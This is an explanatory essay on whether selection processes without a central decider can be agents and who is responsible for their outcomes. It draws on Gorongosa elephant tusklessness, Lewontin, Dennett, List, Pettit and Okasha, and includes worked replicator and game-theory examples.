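# Agency and responsibility in selection processes that have no central decider

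## What is a selection process with no central decider?

In a selection process, some variants persist, spread or gain influence more than others because of how they differ. Natural selection is the best-known example, and people often compare bee swarms and markets with it. A central decider is a single part or member that compares the options and settles the outcome for the whole system. Many selection processes produce outcomes without one, which raises the questions of whether the process itself could be an agent and who is responsible for what it brings about.

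The elephants of Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique went through a process of this kind during the civil war of 1977 to 1992, when the armies on both sides hunted them for ivory. Some of the females had no tusks. In *Ivory poaching and the rapid evolution of tusklessness in African elephants*, Campbell-Staton, Arnold and colleagues (2021) used old video footage, later sightings and genome sequences to reconstruct what happened next. The population fell from about 2,500 in 1972 to about 240 in 2000. Tuskless animals made up 18.5% of the females before the war and 50.9% of the females that survived it. A population that shrinks so far can change its make-up by chance, so the researchers simulated the same collapse with equal chances of survival for both kinds of female, and a rise that large almost never occurred. They estimated that tuskless females survived at more than five times the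 rate of tusked ones. Among females born after the war, 33% had no tusks.

Soldiers decided to shoot particular animals because they wanted tusks, and a herd with fewer tusks was against their interests. A selection criterion here means whatever determines which variants persist or spread. In this case it was the lack of ivory, and nobody chose it as a criterion.

### Lewontin's three conditions

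The standard account of what such a process needs comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three conditions:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology or behaviour (variation).
2. Different variants survive and reproduce at different rates (differences in fitness).
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity).

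While all three conditions hold, the population will evolve. Lewontin stressed how little this assumes. Any mechanism of inheritance will do, including culture. The variants need not compete for scarce resources, since two strains of bacteria with plenty of food undergo selection if one divides faster. Nor do variants need to be alive. Lewontin described experiments by Spiegelman and colleagues in which an enzyme copied bare RNA molecules in a simple mixture. When the mixture contained a chemical that slows copying, the ordinary molecule doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, one mutant would leave about a thousand copies in twenty minutes, and one ordinary molecule about thirty. Without the chemical, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

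Later writers have corrected the wording. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith observed that the third condition is too strong. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller even if height then stops affecting reproduction, so it is enough for the trait to pass from parent to offspring. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) also adds a causal requirement, that the difference between the variants must be part of the reason one out-reproduces the other. If tall individuals have more offspring purely by accident, the population changes, but not by selection for height. The simulation of chance survival in the Gorongosa study is relevant to this requirement.

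Fitness also has to be a rate, best understood as the expected rate at which a type contributes copies to the next round. Godfrey-Smith imagined two types whose members each split into two offspring, one type faster than the other. If the first type splits daily and the second every other day, the first multiplies by 2 each day and the second by about 1.41, so the first takes over even though every individual leaves exactly two offspring.

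Many writers use "selection" more loosely. In a manuscript of about 1971, the geneticist George Price sought a definition that would fit chemistry, history and shopping as well as biology. *The Nature of Selection* (Price, 1995) says that selection occurs whenever the amounts that come out of a process depend, in a non-random way, on some property of what went in. Teeth outlasting softer remains in the ground would count, and so would taking one book from a shelf. The definition requires neither heredity nor reproduction. Price called the plainest cases "subset selection", because what is left at the end is part of what was there at the start, whereas offspring are new individuals. He deliberately left out preference and decision-making so that the definition would fit a person choosing and a natural force equally well. On his account, showing that selection took place does not settle whether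 anyone chose.

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, also drops the requirement of a population. A single system can undergo selection if its features vary at random, some of its states last longer than others, and each state's persistence resembles that of the states just before it. Arthur gives the example of a lock with 23 letter wheels and one correct phrase. Someone who spins all the wheels once a second would need about 10<sup>25</sup> years to hit the phrase. If every wheel that lands on its correct letter stays put, the search takes about ten minutes, even though there is only one lock and it does not reproduce. On this account, Lewontin's conditions are the special case in which the system is a population whose members reproduce. *How Information Evolves* (2026) assumes even less. It argues that in any open chemical system with a steady supply of material, some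 structures outlast others, so they become more common and supply more of the parts from which new structures form. *Increasingly Radical Claims about Heredity and Fitness* (2022) argues, against the classical account, that selection does not require heredity.

Part of this disagreement is about words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* distinguishes a "focused" use of the term, which covers only the effect of traits on survival and reproduction and doesn't require heredity, from a "capacious" use, which covers the whole cycle, including inheritance. But something has to preserve the gains from one round of selection for the next to build on them, whether genes or wheels that stay where they are.

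The elephants illustrate both uses. The rise in tusklessness from 18.5% to 50.9% reflects which elephants died, and Godfrey-Smith treats such culling as part of natural selection but not sufficient for it. The other part is inheritance, and the 33% rate among females born after the war shows that the trait passed to a new generation. Campbell-Staton and colleagues checked inheritance in families and found that 21 of 23 daughters of two-tusked mothers had two tusks. Of 47 daughters of tuskless mothers, 21 had none, 19 had two and 7 had one. The pattern fits a gene variant on the X chromosome that kills the males who inherit it. A tuskless mother passes the variant to only about half her daughters, so some fall from 50.9% was to be expected once the shooting stopped.

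### One round, worked through

The arithmetic of selection is short. Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the share of type *i* in the population and *f<sub>i</sub>* its fitness. The discrete replicator equation, in the form that Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, gives it, multiplies each share by the type's fitness divided by the average fitness:

$$x_i' = x_i\,\frac{f_i}{\bar f}, \qquad \bar f = \sum_j x_j f_j$$

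If three types have shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and fitnesses of 1, 2 and 3, their average fitness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.7.

| Type | Share | Fitness | Share × fitness | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.29 |
| B | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.35 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.35 |

After one round, B and C have equal shares because B's larger starting share offsets its lower fitness. If the fitnesses don't change, C has 51% after the second round and 97% after the tenth.

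The average fitness in the formula converts head-counts into shares, and nothing in the population has to compare the options on behalf of the whole. Suppose the population has 100 members, 50 of type A, 30 of B and 20 of C. Each A leaves one copy, each B two and each C three, which gives 50, 60 and 60, or 170 in all. Nothing else happens in the population, and no member knows the average or needs to. The average fitness enters the formula only when an observer divides each count by the total to get shares. Type C eventually becomes the most common because each C leaves more copies than each A or B.

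The equation cannot introduce new types, since a type whose share is zero stays at zero; Akyıldız discusses an extended version with a term for mutation. Fitnesses can change with the current shares, as when each of two types does better the rarer it is. Such a population can settle at half and half and stay there, so selection may be acting even when the shares are not changing.

Some early critics of Darwin thought that natural selection needed an intelligent "chooser" to watch over it. Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently, told Darwin about these critics in *From A. R. Wallace 2 July 1866*. He blamed the word "selection" and Darwin's habit of writing about nature as if it were a person. Nature, he added, does not so much select special variations as exterminate the worst ones. He proposed Herbert Spencer's phrase "survival of the fittest" instead. In *To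 A. R. Wallace 5 July 1866*, Darwin agreed that the phrase had merits but complained that it could not be used as a noun governing a verb. He also still saw some advantage in using the same term for natural selection and the work of breeders. In the fifth edition of the *Origin*, he put both "natural selection" and "survival of the fittest" in the heading of the fourth chapter.

Selection can have a central decider. In animal breeding, one person compares the animals and decides which will have young. Godfrey-Smith notes that the distinction between natural and artificial selection has no theoretical importance in biology, and that preference and choice play a key part in many cases of natural selection. In Gorongosa, many people with rifles chose which elephants to shoot, each for their own reasons, but nobody chose between a tusked herd and a tuskless one.

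### Voting and command

Groups also reach outcomes by voting and by command, and the differences matter when asking who is responsible for the result. In a vote, members form judgments about the options and a rule combines those judgments. *Majority rule can help solve difficult tasks* describes majority and plurality voting as the most typical rules in human societies. A vote needs no central decider, but it does need members who judge the options, whereas the RNA molecules in the test tube made no judgments.

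Under command, one member assigns tasks to the others. In his 1937 essay *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase contrasted command with the price system. In economic theory, workers and materials move to wherever prices are higher, but inside a firm, a workman moves from one department to another because someone has ordered him to. In the study of animal groups, *From Social Network (Centralized vs. Decentralized) to Collective Decision-Making* similarly distinguishes "unshared consensus", in which one individual or sub-group decides for the rest, from "shared consensus", in which every member takes an equal part.

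One way to distinguish command, voting and selection is to ask what would have to change for the result to change. Under command, the commander would have to decide differently. In a vote, enough members would have to judge differently, or the rule that combines their judgments would have to change. In a selection process, the available variants or the selection criterion would have to change, and a member's opinion about the outcome has no effect unless it alters one of these.

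Real systems mix all three. Coase's firm runs on orders internally but competes for customers. Ants and honeybees moving to a new nest use a quorum response, in which an individual becomes more likely to join a course of action once it perceives that a certain number of others have joined. This resembles a vote because numbers count, and selection because one option spreads at the expense of the rest. In Gorongosa, the armies were directed by command, while the herd they hunted changed by selection.

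### Four meanings of "responsible"

"The soldiers were responsible for the tuskless elephants" can mean at least four things. It may mean only that the soldiers caused the change, as a drought is responsible for a failed harvest. It may mean that they deserve blame for it. Philosophers usually hold that blame requires control over what one did and some awareness of what one was doing, and a soldier who knew he was killing an elephant may have had no idea that he was altering the next generation. "Responsible" can also mean having a duty to repair the damage or prevent more of it, which can fall on people who caused none of it, such as the managers who look after the park today. Finally, it can mean being liable, which is having a legal duty to compensate or to undergo punishment. The law sometimes imposes liability without any finding of moral fault.

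A person can be responsible in one of these senses but not another. For example, they can owe repair without deserving blame, or deserve blame for something no court will act on. "Nobody was responsible" is therefore ambiguous. In the elephants' case it is false in the causal sense, though it may be true in another.

Whether a selection process is an agent is a separate question. An agent is, roughly, a system with states that represent how things are, states that set goals, and the capacity to act on both. A dog is probably an agent in this sense. Few people think a dog that bites a child deserves blame as an adult would, because blame requires a moral agent, one able to grasp moral reasons and act on them. The dog's owner may well have to pay compensation, though. So if natural selection or a market turned out to be an agent, it would remain open whether anyone could blame it, and its agency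 would not excuse the people around it.

If the process in Gorongosa was not an agent, that does not settle who is to blame either. It rules out one candidate and leaves the soldiers, their officers and the buyers of the ivory, each of whom contributed something, knew something and could have stopped something. One of them may be to blame for the whole result, or each may be to blame for a part. It may also be that none of them controlled or foresaw enough to be blamed for the change in the herd, as opposed to the killing. Finding out requires looking at what those people did and knew.

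## What would make such a process an agent?

In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List defines an intentional agent as something with representational states that encode its "beliefs", motivational states that encode its "desires" or "goals", and a capacity to act on its environment in pursuit of those goals and in line with those beliefs. In his example, someone walks to the kitchen because they want tea and believe there is some there. None of the three conditions mentions consciousness, a brain or a part in charge of the rest. A system could meet them with its beliefs spread over many members, provided that the whole acts on those beliefs.

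### From useful explanation to real agent

It is harder to say when a collective meets the conditions. "Microsoft intends to increase profits" might be shorthand for what its managers, directors or shareholders intend. List thinks it can be literally true, and he argues for this from the way social scientists explain things:

- **Premise 1.** We cannot make sense of how certain organised collectives behave without treating them as intentional agents.
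- **Premise 2.** If we cannot explain an entity's behaviour without ascribing some property to it, we have a provisional justification for assuming that it really has that property.
- **Conclusion.** We have a provisional justification for assuming that these collectives really are intentional agents.

The evidence for Premise 1 comes from the social sciences. Economists model firms as rational actors, and scholars of international relations modelled the Cold War as a two-player game between the United States and the Soviet Union. The premise excludes groups such as the pedestrians on a street, because treating them as one agent explains nothing about them. List holds that in a strike the agents are still the individual workers, even though they produce a joint effect. Disagreement inside a firm does not count against its agency, as long as we still need to treat the firm as an agent to explain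 its overall behaviour.

Premise 2 rests on the principle that our best scientific theories are the guide to what exists. Physicists cannot explain certain phenomena without gravity or electromagnetic fields, and that is a reason to think both are real. But scientists also rely on descriptions they know to be false. Daniel Dennett's *Real Patterns* (1991) mentions Newton's mechanics where Einstein's is more accurate, single genes "for" inherited traits, and perfectly rational traders with perfect information. If "cannot explain" means "cannot explain in practice", Premise 2 might imply that perfect traders are real. If it means "cannot explain even in principle", Premise 2 is more plausible but Premise 1 becomes doubtful, because someone with unlimited time might explain a firm's conduct person by person.

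Premise 2 is defensible if the word "provisional" limits it to what survives when scientists correct their simplifications. List allows that there can be special reasons to doubt a theory, and a known simplification is such a reason. For instance, economists can drop the assumption of perfect information, and the trader in their theory then makes mistakes but is still an agent. List's realism depends on whether a firm's agency would survive a good enough theory of its members, which is an open empirical question.

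The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez objects for a different reason. As Fourie (2026) recounts in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, Velasquez holds that only individual persons have beliefs and intentions in the full sense, because only they have conscious minds. A corporation has only "as if" beliefs and intentions. List's definition does not require a conscious mind. Adding that requirement would exclude a firm run by a single dictator as well as one run by votes.

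Premise 1 is the obstacle to calling natural selection an agent. The biologists who studied the Gorongosa elephants explained the spread of tusklessness by comparing survival rates. Saying that the process wanted to rid the herd of tusks would have added nothing to their explanation.

### The intentional stance and real patterns

Dennett's test is whether treating a thing as an agent predicts its behaviour well. Taking the intentional stance towards something means assuming that it has beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do what a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would do. The alternatives are to predict from the laws of nature (the physical stance) or from what the thing is built to do (the design stance). Anything "usefully and voluminously predictable" from the intentional stance counts as an intentional system. List notes that volcanoes and the solar system fail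 this test because physics predicts them better.

Critics think the test admits too much. One can say that a thermostat closed its switch because it perceived that the room was below 65 degrees, wanted it at 65 and thought that closing the switch would help. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett objected that explanations of this kind should unify facts that a mechanical explanation leaves unconnected. An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many cues, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases, so we learn something new by saying that it wants food. We learn nothing comparable by saying that the thermostat wants a warmer room, because it does one thing by one mechanism.

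Almost anything can be described as having a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) point out in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 °C could be said to have the goal of 20 °C. A rock can be described as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, any behaviour is consistent with maximising a reward that is always zero, since every action scores equally well.

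Dennett replies that only some of these descriptions pick out a real pattern. He illustrates this with pictures made of 900 dots, in which runs of ten black dots alternate with runs of ten white ones and a random process has changed some of the dots. Sending a picture dot by dot takes 900 bits, but one can instead send the rule and a list of exceptions. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits, so a picture with nine wrong dots needs about 90 bits plus the rule. If each dot has a 50% chance of being flipped, the rule saves nothing. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found that description.

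Attributing a goal to the rock fails this standard, because it lets us predict nothing that we couldn't predict from the rock's weight and shape. The thermostat is marginal, since describing its mechanism takes only slightly longer than describing what it wants. At the other extreme, Dennett describes a chess computer built inside the Game of Life, a grid whose cells all obey one rule. A cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, stays as it is if exactly two are, and otherwise turns off. An observer can work out the computer's likely next move in their head by treating it as a player trying to win, whereas applying the rule would require tracking trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. No cell is in charge of the others, although the machine they form does have a part that reads and writes its tape.

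The order in an agent's behaviour does not have to come from one orderly process inside it. Dennett thinks it can arise from the combined effect of very many small events, "as if by a hidden hand", and that selection can lead systems to follow good rules that are not spelled out anywhere in them. On this view, selection can shape agents. Selection itself would qualify as an agent only if treating it as one predicted evolution better than counting survivors did.

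### Dealing with a group as a person

A customer who signs a contract with a firm treats it much like another person, one who makes a promise and can be held to it. Such dealings are central for Philip Pettit, who developed the theory of group agency with List. In his view, we recognise a group as an agent by treating it as a person and finding that it can do its part. Pettit (2023) distinguishes five elements of group agency: the group pursues its purposes flexibly, its members acquiesce in the arrangement, they authorise a voice to speak for the group, they construct what that voice will say, and the group can commit itself. Constructing the voice takes work because majority votes on connected questions can contradict each other, a problem known as the discursive dilemma.

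Of the four accounts, this one comes closest to requiring a centre, because someone or something has to speak for the whole. But the spokesperson doesn't have to make the group's decisions, and could just read out the result of a ballot. The account does require members who understand what it is to authorise and to promise. Pettit does not deny that simpler things are agents, since he writes that by all accounts an agent is a system that acts to bring about certain purposes. The other elements of the account concern a more demanding kind of agent that other people can hold to its word.

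*Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency* (Townsend 2013) raises a puzzle about how such a group could begin. For Pettit, individuals become a corporate person by undertaking to reason together as a collective. But undertaking something seems to be the act of an agent, and the collective is not yet an agent. Perhaps the members can set up the arrangement as individuals, but then the founding commitment is theirs and not the group's.

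### Systems that maintain themselves

Someone built the thermostat, someone decides where it ends and the wall begins, and someone chose 20 °C. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, in *Defining Agency* (2009), require an agent to supply its own boundary and its own standards. They set three conditions:

- **Individuality.** The system marks itself off from its surroundings.
- **Interactional asymmetry.** The system is an active source of what passes between it and its surroundings.
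- **Normativity.** The system regulates this activity by norms of its own, which it can fail to meet.

The following examples show what each condition excludes. A gas gets its shape from its container, so it is not an individual. A person with a Parkinson's tremor is an individual and the source of the movement, but the movement follows no norm. A kitten warmed by its mother gets something it needs, but the mother produces the warmth. A bacterium that uses its own metabolism to steer towards food meets all three conditions.

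The second condition needs care, because any system and its environment affect each other. Barandiaran and colleagues write:

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt}=G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S)$$

Here *S* is the state of the system, *E* the state of the environment and *Q* the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical, but in the third the system's own state changes *p*, which is part of *Q*, during some interval *T*. A diver in mid-air falls by the same laws as someone who slipped off the cliff, but the diver's muscles changed the conditions under which body and ground were interacting.

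On this account, norms come from the risk of falling apart. A living cell is a network of interdependent processes, each of which would run down if cut off from the rest. Some conditions are therefore good or bad for the cell regardless of what an observer thinks. Being alive is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and the processes in the network could be patterns of brain activity or social habits. Tomczyk argues in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that this approach can show that group systems are autonomous agents, while accounts based on intention cannot. More recent work in the same tradition is stricter about self-maintenance. In *A Matter of Time*, Amahury J. (2026) distinguishes autonomy, in which a system regenerates its own constraints, from agency, in which it also adjusts its interactions with the environment in anticipation.

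Barandiaran and colleagues go further than anyone else here in holding that an agent's regulation must not come from a subsystem in charge of it, "a kind of central controller". A subsystem that follows a fixed norm, whatever state the rest of the system is in, acts on the system like an outside constraint. A detached central decider would therefore count against agency, but a brain that responds to its body's needs would not.

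### Does agency depend on the observer?

Dennett accepts, as an awkward consequence of his view, that two different interpretations of a person's beliefs and desires can pick out equally real patterns, and that the choice between them is up to the observer. Brown and Jones, for example, might interpret the same woman differently but predict her behaviour equally well overall. Brown wrongly expects her to order the steak and counts the error as noise, while Jones gets that right and goes wrong elsewhere.

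Abel and colleagues extend this from beliefs to agency. They adapt the 2009 conditions into four and argue that each calls for a choice that the facts do not settle:

- **Boundary.** A person feeling their way with a stick may or may not include the stick.
- **Source of action.** Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables the modeller puts into it.
- **Goal.** Any behaviour fits some goal, so the observer needs a principle for setting trivial goals aside.
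- **Adaptation.** A fixed rule that gives different outputs for different inputs is adaptive if any change of output counts, and not adaptive if only a change of rule counts.

Together these choices make up a reference frame, and a system is an agent only relative to one. Abel and colleagues present this as a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to future work. *Agency in Physics* (2020) reaches a similar view from physics. When physicists say what will happen "if we compress the gas", they leave out the physical causes that led someone to compress it and use the language of agency instead.

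Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, reply that this turns agency into a property of a perspective, so that it could no longer serve as an objective feature of a system. They look for something measurable inside the system instead. A Class I system responds to its present input and has no memory. A Class II system has memory but transforms its input by a fixed rule. In a Class III system the rule itself changes with the system's past outputs:

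$$R_t = \mathcal{T}_t[I_t] + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{t+1} = \mathcal{G}(\mathcal{T}_t, R_t)$$

The output *R* at time *t* is the input *I* transformed by the current rule 𝒯, plus noise *ε*, and 𝒢 then updates the rule. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, and that not all of them are. They simulated one device of each class. When driven by a repeating signal, the device with a fixed rule and a memory kept tracing the same loop, while the adaptive device's loop drifted.

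The hierarchy depends on the observer more than its designers hope. Kagan and colleagues place on/off thermostats in Class I but give the "bang-bang" thermostat, which is also an on/off device, as an example of Class II. The thermostat in their simulation follows a timer and ignores its input, so it doesn't regulate anything. Natural selection is just as hard to place. If we treat the shares of the types as the population's state, which changes according to a fixed replicator equation, the population is in Class II. If we treat the mixture of types as the rule by which the population responds to its environment, each round changes the rule and the population is in Class III.

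Barandiaran and colleagues have a better argument against making boundaries a matter of choice. If an agent needs an observer to draw its boundary, that observer needs another observer, and so on without end. So some system must draw its own boundary, as living cells do. Abel and colleagues require only that an agent have a boundary, not that it produce one, so their stick example counts against a weaker condition than the original. Abel and colleagues could still answer that someone has to decide which dependencies between processes count. That seems right for firms and ecosystems, but it gives little reason to doubt that a bacterium has a boundary.

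Even where agency depends on a frame, some frames are better than others. An observer can test a choice of boundary and goal by using it to make predictions, so a claim that a process is an agent should state both.

### Four cases compared

The table applies the four accounts to a thermostat, a crowd of pedestrians, a firm and natural selection.

| | List's conditions | Intentional stance | Dealings as a person | Self-maintenance |
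|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Contested: it has a reading, a setting and a switch, but the mechanism explains them | Contested: the stance works but saves little | No: it cannot commit itself | No: people set its boundary and its norm |
| Pedestrians | No | No | No | No |
| Firm | Yes, but contested: perhaps only "as if" | Yes | Yes | Contested: its routines sustain each other, but law helps to draw its boundary |
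| Natural selection | Contested: it is unclear what its beliefs and goals would be | Contested: counting survivors may predict as well | No: it has no voice | No: it does not act to keep itself going |

None of the entries marked "No" is explained by the lack of a central decider. The thermostat has a single part that controls the whole device, yet it does not count as an agent on two of the accounts. A firm whose members run it by ballot has no central decider, but it can count as an agent on most of them. The pedestrians do not qualify because they have no shared goals or joint beliefs and nothing holds them together as a group, and a traffic officer directing them would not make them one agent.

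The entries for the thermostat and the firm are contested for other reasons. Whether the thermostat is an agent depends on whether an agent's goal can come from outside it. For the firm, people disagree about whether belief requires consciousness and whether a firm produces its own boundary or gets it from the law.

Natural selection raises all of these difficulties. The share of tuskless female elephants in Gorongosa after the war reflected what the hunters had done, but that does not obviously make it a belief. To have a goal, a thing would need at least what the philosopher Samir Okasha calls unity of purpose, meaning that its traits serve one overall end. It is clearer that natural selection does not maintain itself. As type C takes over in the three-type example, selection uses up the variation it needs, and nothing in the process acts to restore that variation.

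It is also unclear what the supposed agent includes. If it is only the elephant herd, the selection criterion came from outside it, from the hunters' demand for ivory. If it includes the hunters too, it would have been pursuing tusklessness through the actions of people who wanted tusks.

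## Does natural selection pursue a goal?

Biologists talk about goals in two ways, which Samir Okasha distinguished in a 2018 book. Type 1 agential thinking treats something that evolved as an agent, usually an organism but sometimes a gene or a group. For example, biologists may say that a cactus grows spines to keep herbivores off, or that a female rat kills her injured pups because she doesn't want to waste food on them. Type 2 treats natural selection itself as an agent, often under the name of Mother Nature. Biologists may say, for instance, that nature chose the cactus's spines.

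In *Does a porpoise have a purpose?*, an episode of the Big Biology podcast, Okasha said that treating organisms as agents (type 1) is good in certain cases, but treating natural selection as an agent (type 2) is generally bad. He doesn't think a cactus literally wants anything, since it has no mental picture of a goal, but the metaphor can be useful when it reflects something real. Wilson's review of Okasha's book *Agents and Goals in Evolution* lists three kinds of biological fact that Okasha thinks can support the metaphor: some behaviour is directed at an end, organisms adjust what they do to their circumstances, and they have adaptations, which are traits that evolved because of the advantage they gave.

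Some biologists reject a stronger version of type 1, which holds that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain organisms' agency. *Biological agency* argues that current biology doesn't support this idea, and that feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better. Okasha isn't committed to the stronger version. He treats "the rat doesn't want to waste food" as a compressed explanation of why the behaviour evolved.

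Okasha objects to type 2 because it encourages a false picture of evolution. Darwin wrote that natural selection is "daily and hourly scrutinising" every variation, and then told readers not to worry about the metaphor. Okasha thinks Darwin was cavalier. The metaphor fits only the simplest kind of selection, in which a few variants compete in a fixed environment and the fitness of each doesn't depend on how common it is. The fittest variant then takes over, and average fitness rises to a maximum. If selection always worked like that, one could reasonably say that it aims at fitness.

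### Fisher's theorem

The best-known mathematical support for the claim is the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the geneticist R. A. Fisher published in 1930. According to Fisher, fitness increases at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. A variance is never negative, so on a quick reading the theorem implies that average fitness can never fall.

The theorem is narrower than that. It covers only the part of the change that comes directly from shifts in gene frequencies, and it holds everything else fixed, including the social and genetic surroundings in which each gene has its effects. For types that copy themselves exactly, a simple version follows from the replicator equation:

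$$\sum_i (x_i' - x_i)\,f_i \;=\; \frac{\sum_i x_i f_i^2}{\bar f} - \bar f \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f}$$

The left-hand side is how much average fitness would change if the types' shares changed but each type kept its old fitness. In the earlier example with types A, B and C, average fitness was 1.7. The variance is 0.61, so the average rises by 0.61/1.7, or about 0.36, to 2.06. The three fitnesses stayed fixed in that example, so this is the whole change. The average keeps rising towards 3, the fitness of type C, as C takes over.

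### When selection lowers average fitness

But an individual's fitness often depends on what others do. Suppose individuals in a population meet in random pairs, each either cooperates or defects, and offspring behave as their parent did. Two cooperators leave 3 offspring each, and two defectors leave 1 each. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator leaves none and the defector leaves 5. This is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

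If *x* is the share of cooperators, the fitnesses are:

$$f_C = 3x, \qquad f_D = 5x + (1-x) = 1+4x, \qquad \bar f = 1 + 3x - x^2$$

When 90% of the population are cooperators, a cooperator leaves 2.7 copies on average and a defector leaves 4.6, so the population average is 2.89. The cooperators' share then falls to 0.9 × 2.7/2.89, or about 84%, which lowers the population average to 2.82.

| Round | Share of cooperators | Average fitness |
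|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 2.89 |
| 1 | 84% | 2.82 |
| 2 | 75% | 2.69 |
| 3 | 63% | 2.50 |
| 5 | 31% | 1.84 |
| 8 | 0.7% | 1.02 |

A defector always leaves 1 + *x* more copies than a cooperator, so the cooperators' share keeps shrinking, and the average number of copies falls towards 1. The population nearly triples in the first round, but by the end it is only replacing itself. Selection alone causes this slowdown, without any bad luck or change in the environment.

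Fisher's theorem still holds in every round. In the first round, the variance in fitness is 0.9 × 0.1 × 1.9², or about 0.325, which gives a direct gain in average fitness of 0.325/2.89, or 0.11. If cooperators and defectors had kept their fitnesses of 2.7 and 4.6, the average would have risen to 3.00. But both types now meet more defectors and so do worse, which lowers the average by 0.19. On net, average fitness falls by 0.07.

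In this population, the environment deteriorates because there are more defectors, and selection is what made them more common. This weakens the reply that selection pushes fitness up while a deteriorating environment drags it down. Okasha makes the same criticism more generally, arguing that the indirect effects of selection are so widespread that it is hard to treat them as outside interference with selection's supposed goal.

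A more cautious proposal is that selection aims at the success of whichever type is currently reproducing fastest. This is true in every round, but only because it restates what selection is, so we can't use it to predict anything new, just as we couldn't with the rock's supposed goal.

### Going round in circles

Selection may never reach a stable outcome. Suppose a population has three types named after the moves in rock-paper-scissors. Each individual leaves 3 copies when it meets the type it beats, 2 when it meets its own type and 1 when it meets the type that beats it. If the population starts with 60% rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors, paper spreads at rock's expense and becomes the most common type in round 5. Scissors then spread because paper is so common, and they become the most common type in round 13. Rock is the most common again in round 23, and the swings get wider as the cycle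 continues.

Average fitness can't be the goal here, because every pair leaves 4 copies between them, so the average is always 2. Selection doesn't consistently favor one type either, since paper replaces rock, scissors replace paper, and rock replaces scissors. Economists usually require a rational agent's preferences to be transitive, so that anyone who prefers paper to rock and scissors to paper also prefers scissors to rock. If these replacements revealed Mother Nature's preferences, those preferences would not meet this requirement.

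As Okasha pointed out on Big Biology, cycles of this kind can appear even in single-gene models where selection is the only force. Theorists have long known this, but he suspects that people who know only a little about evolution often don't, and that talk of selection as a striving agent helps keep them unaware of it.

### Do individuals maximise anything?

Even if selection doesn't maximise average fitness, it might produce individuals that behave as if they were maximising their own. The biologist Alan Grafen has tried to show this in a programme called Formal Darwinism, which connects the equations for gene frequencies with the mathematics of an agent choosing the best available option. Roughly, he wants to prove that when every individual is doing the best it can for its own fitness, selection causes no further change and no possible variant could spread.

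The prisoner's dilemma shows why this is a different claim from Fisher's. In a population made up only of defectors, each leaves 1 copy, and a lone cooperator would leave none. Every defector is therefore doing the best it can, given what the others do. An observer could use type 1 thinking to predict each defector's behaviour correctly, by treating it as a rational agent with the goal of maximising its fitness. But the observer would be badly wrong to assume, as in type 2 thinking, that selection had been trying to raise fitness, since selection lowered the population's average fitness from 2.89 to 1.

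Okasha finds Grafen's question valuable but doesn't think all the steps of the argument succeed. The argument assumes that individuals' effects on fitness add up, which they often don't. Fitness can also depend on the frequencies of the types, and then the population may never reach a state in which every individual is doing the best it can, as the rock-paper-scissors cycle shows. He concludes that the case for seeing organisms as well adapted has to rest on evidence about particular traits, because no theorem guarantees that they are. Whether selection improves the design of organisms over time, and in what sense, is still an unresolved problem. Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues call it long-standing in *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution* and ask what properties a concept of fitness would need in order to solve it.

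In *The agent concept is a scientific tool*, the biologist Andy Gardner (2019) thinks that Okasha has missed the point of Fisher's theorem. In his view, the theorem is important because biologists can use it to identify the agent (the individual organism) and its goal (to maximise its fitness), and it never implied that adaptation would be perfect. Where relatives affect one another's reproduction, the goal becomes inclusive fitness, which also includes an organism's effects on its relatives. A group can be an agent too, but only if selection among its members is absent or negligible, as in a group of clones.

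Okasha replied that Gardner was reading his own agenda into Fisher, and Veit (2021), in *Samir Okasha's Philosophy*, took Okasha's side. The simple version of the theorem above gives them some support. It holds for anything that copies itself, including bare RNA molecules in a test tube, so it can't single out organisms as the agents. Gardner's condition on groups is more informative because it distinguishes some candidates from others. But it depends on whether the parts of a group compete with one another, which is close to Okasha's own test.

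### No foresight

Selection also cannot favor a mutation that reduces reproduction now because it could lead to a gain later. Suppose ordinary members of a large population leave 2.0 copies each. Mutation A alone reduces this to 1.8, as does mutation B alone, but an individual with both leaves 3.0. While ordinary members make up nearly the whole population, the share of A-carriers shrinks by 10% each round, so after twenty rounds about 12% of the original share remains. Unless B arises in one of the few remaining carriers, the population stays at 2.0. A breeder who knew about the double mutant would keep the A-carriers alive. In a small population, A might become common by chance, despite selection against it.

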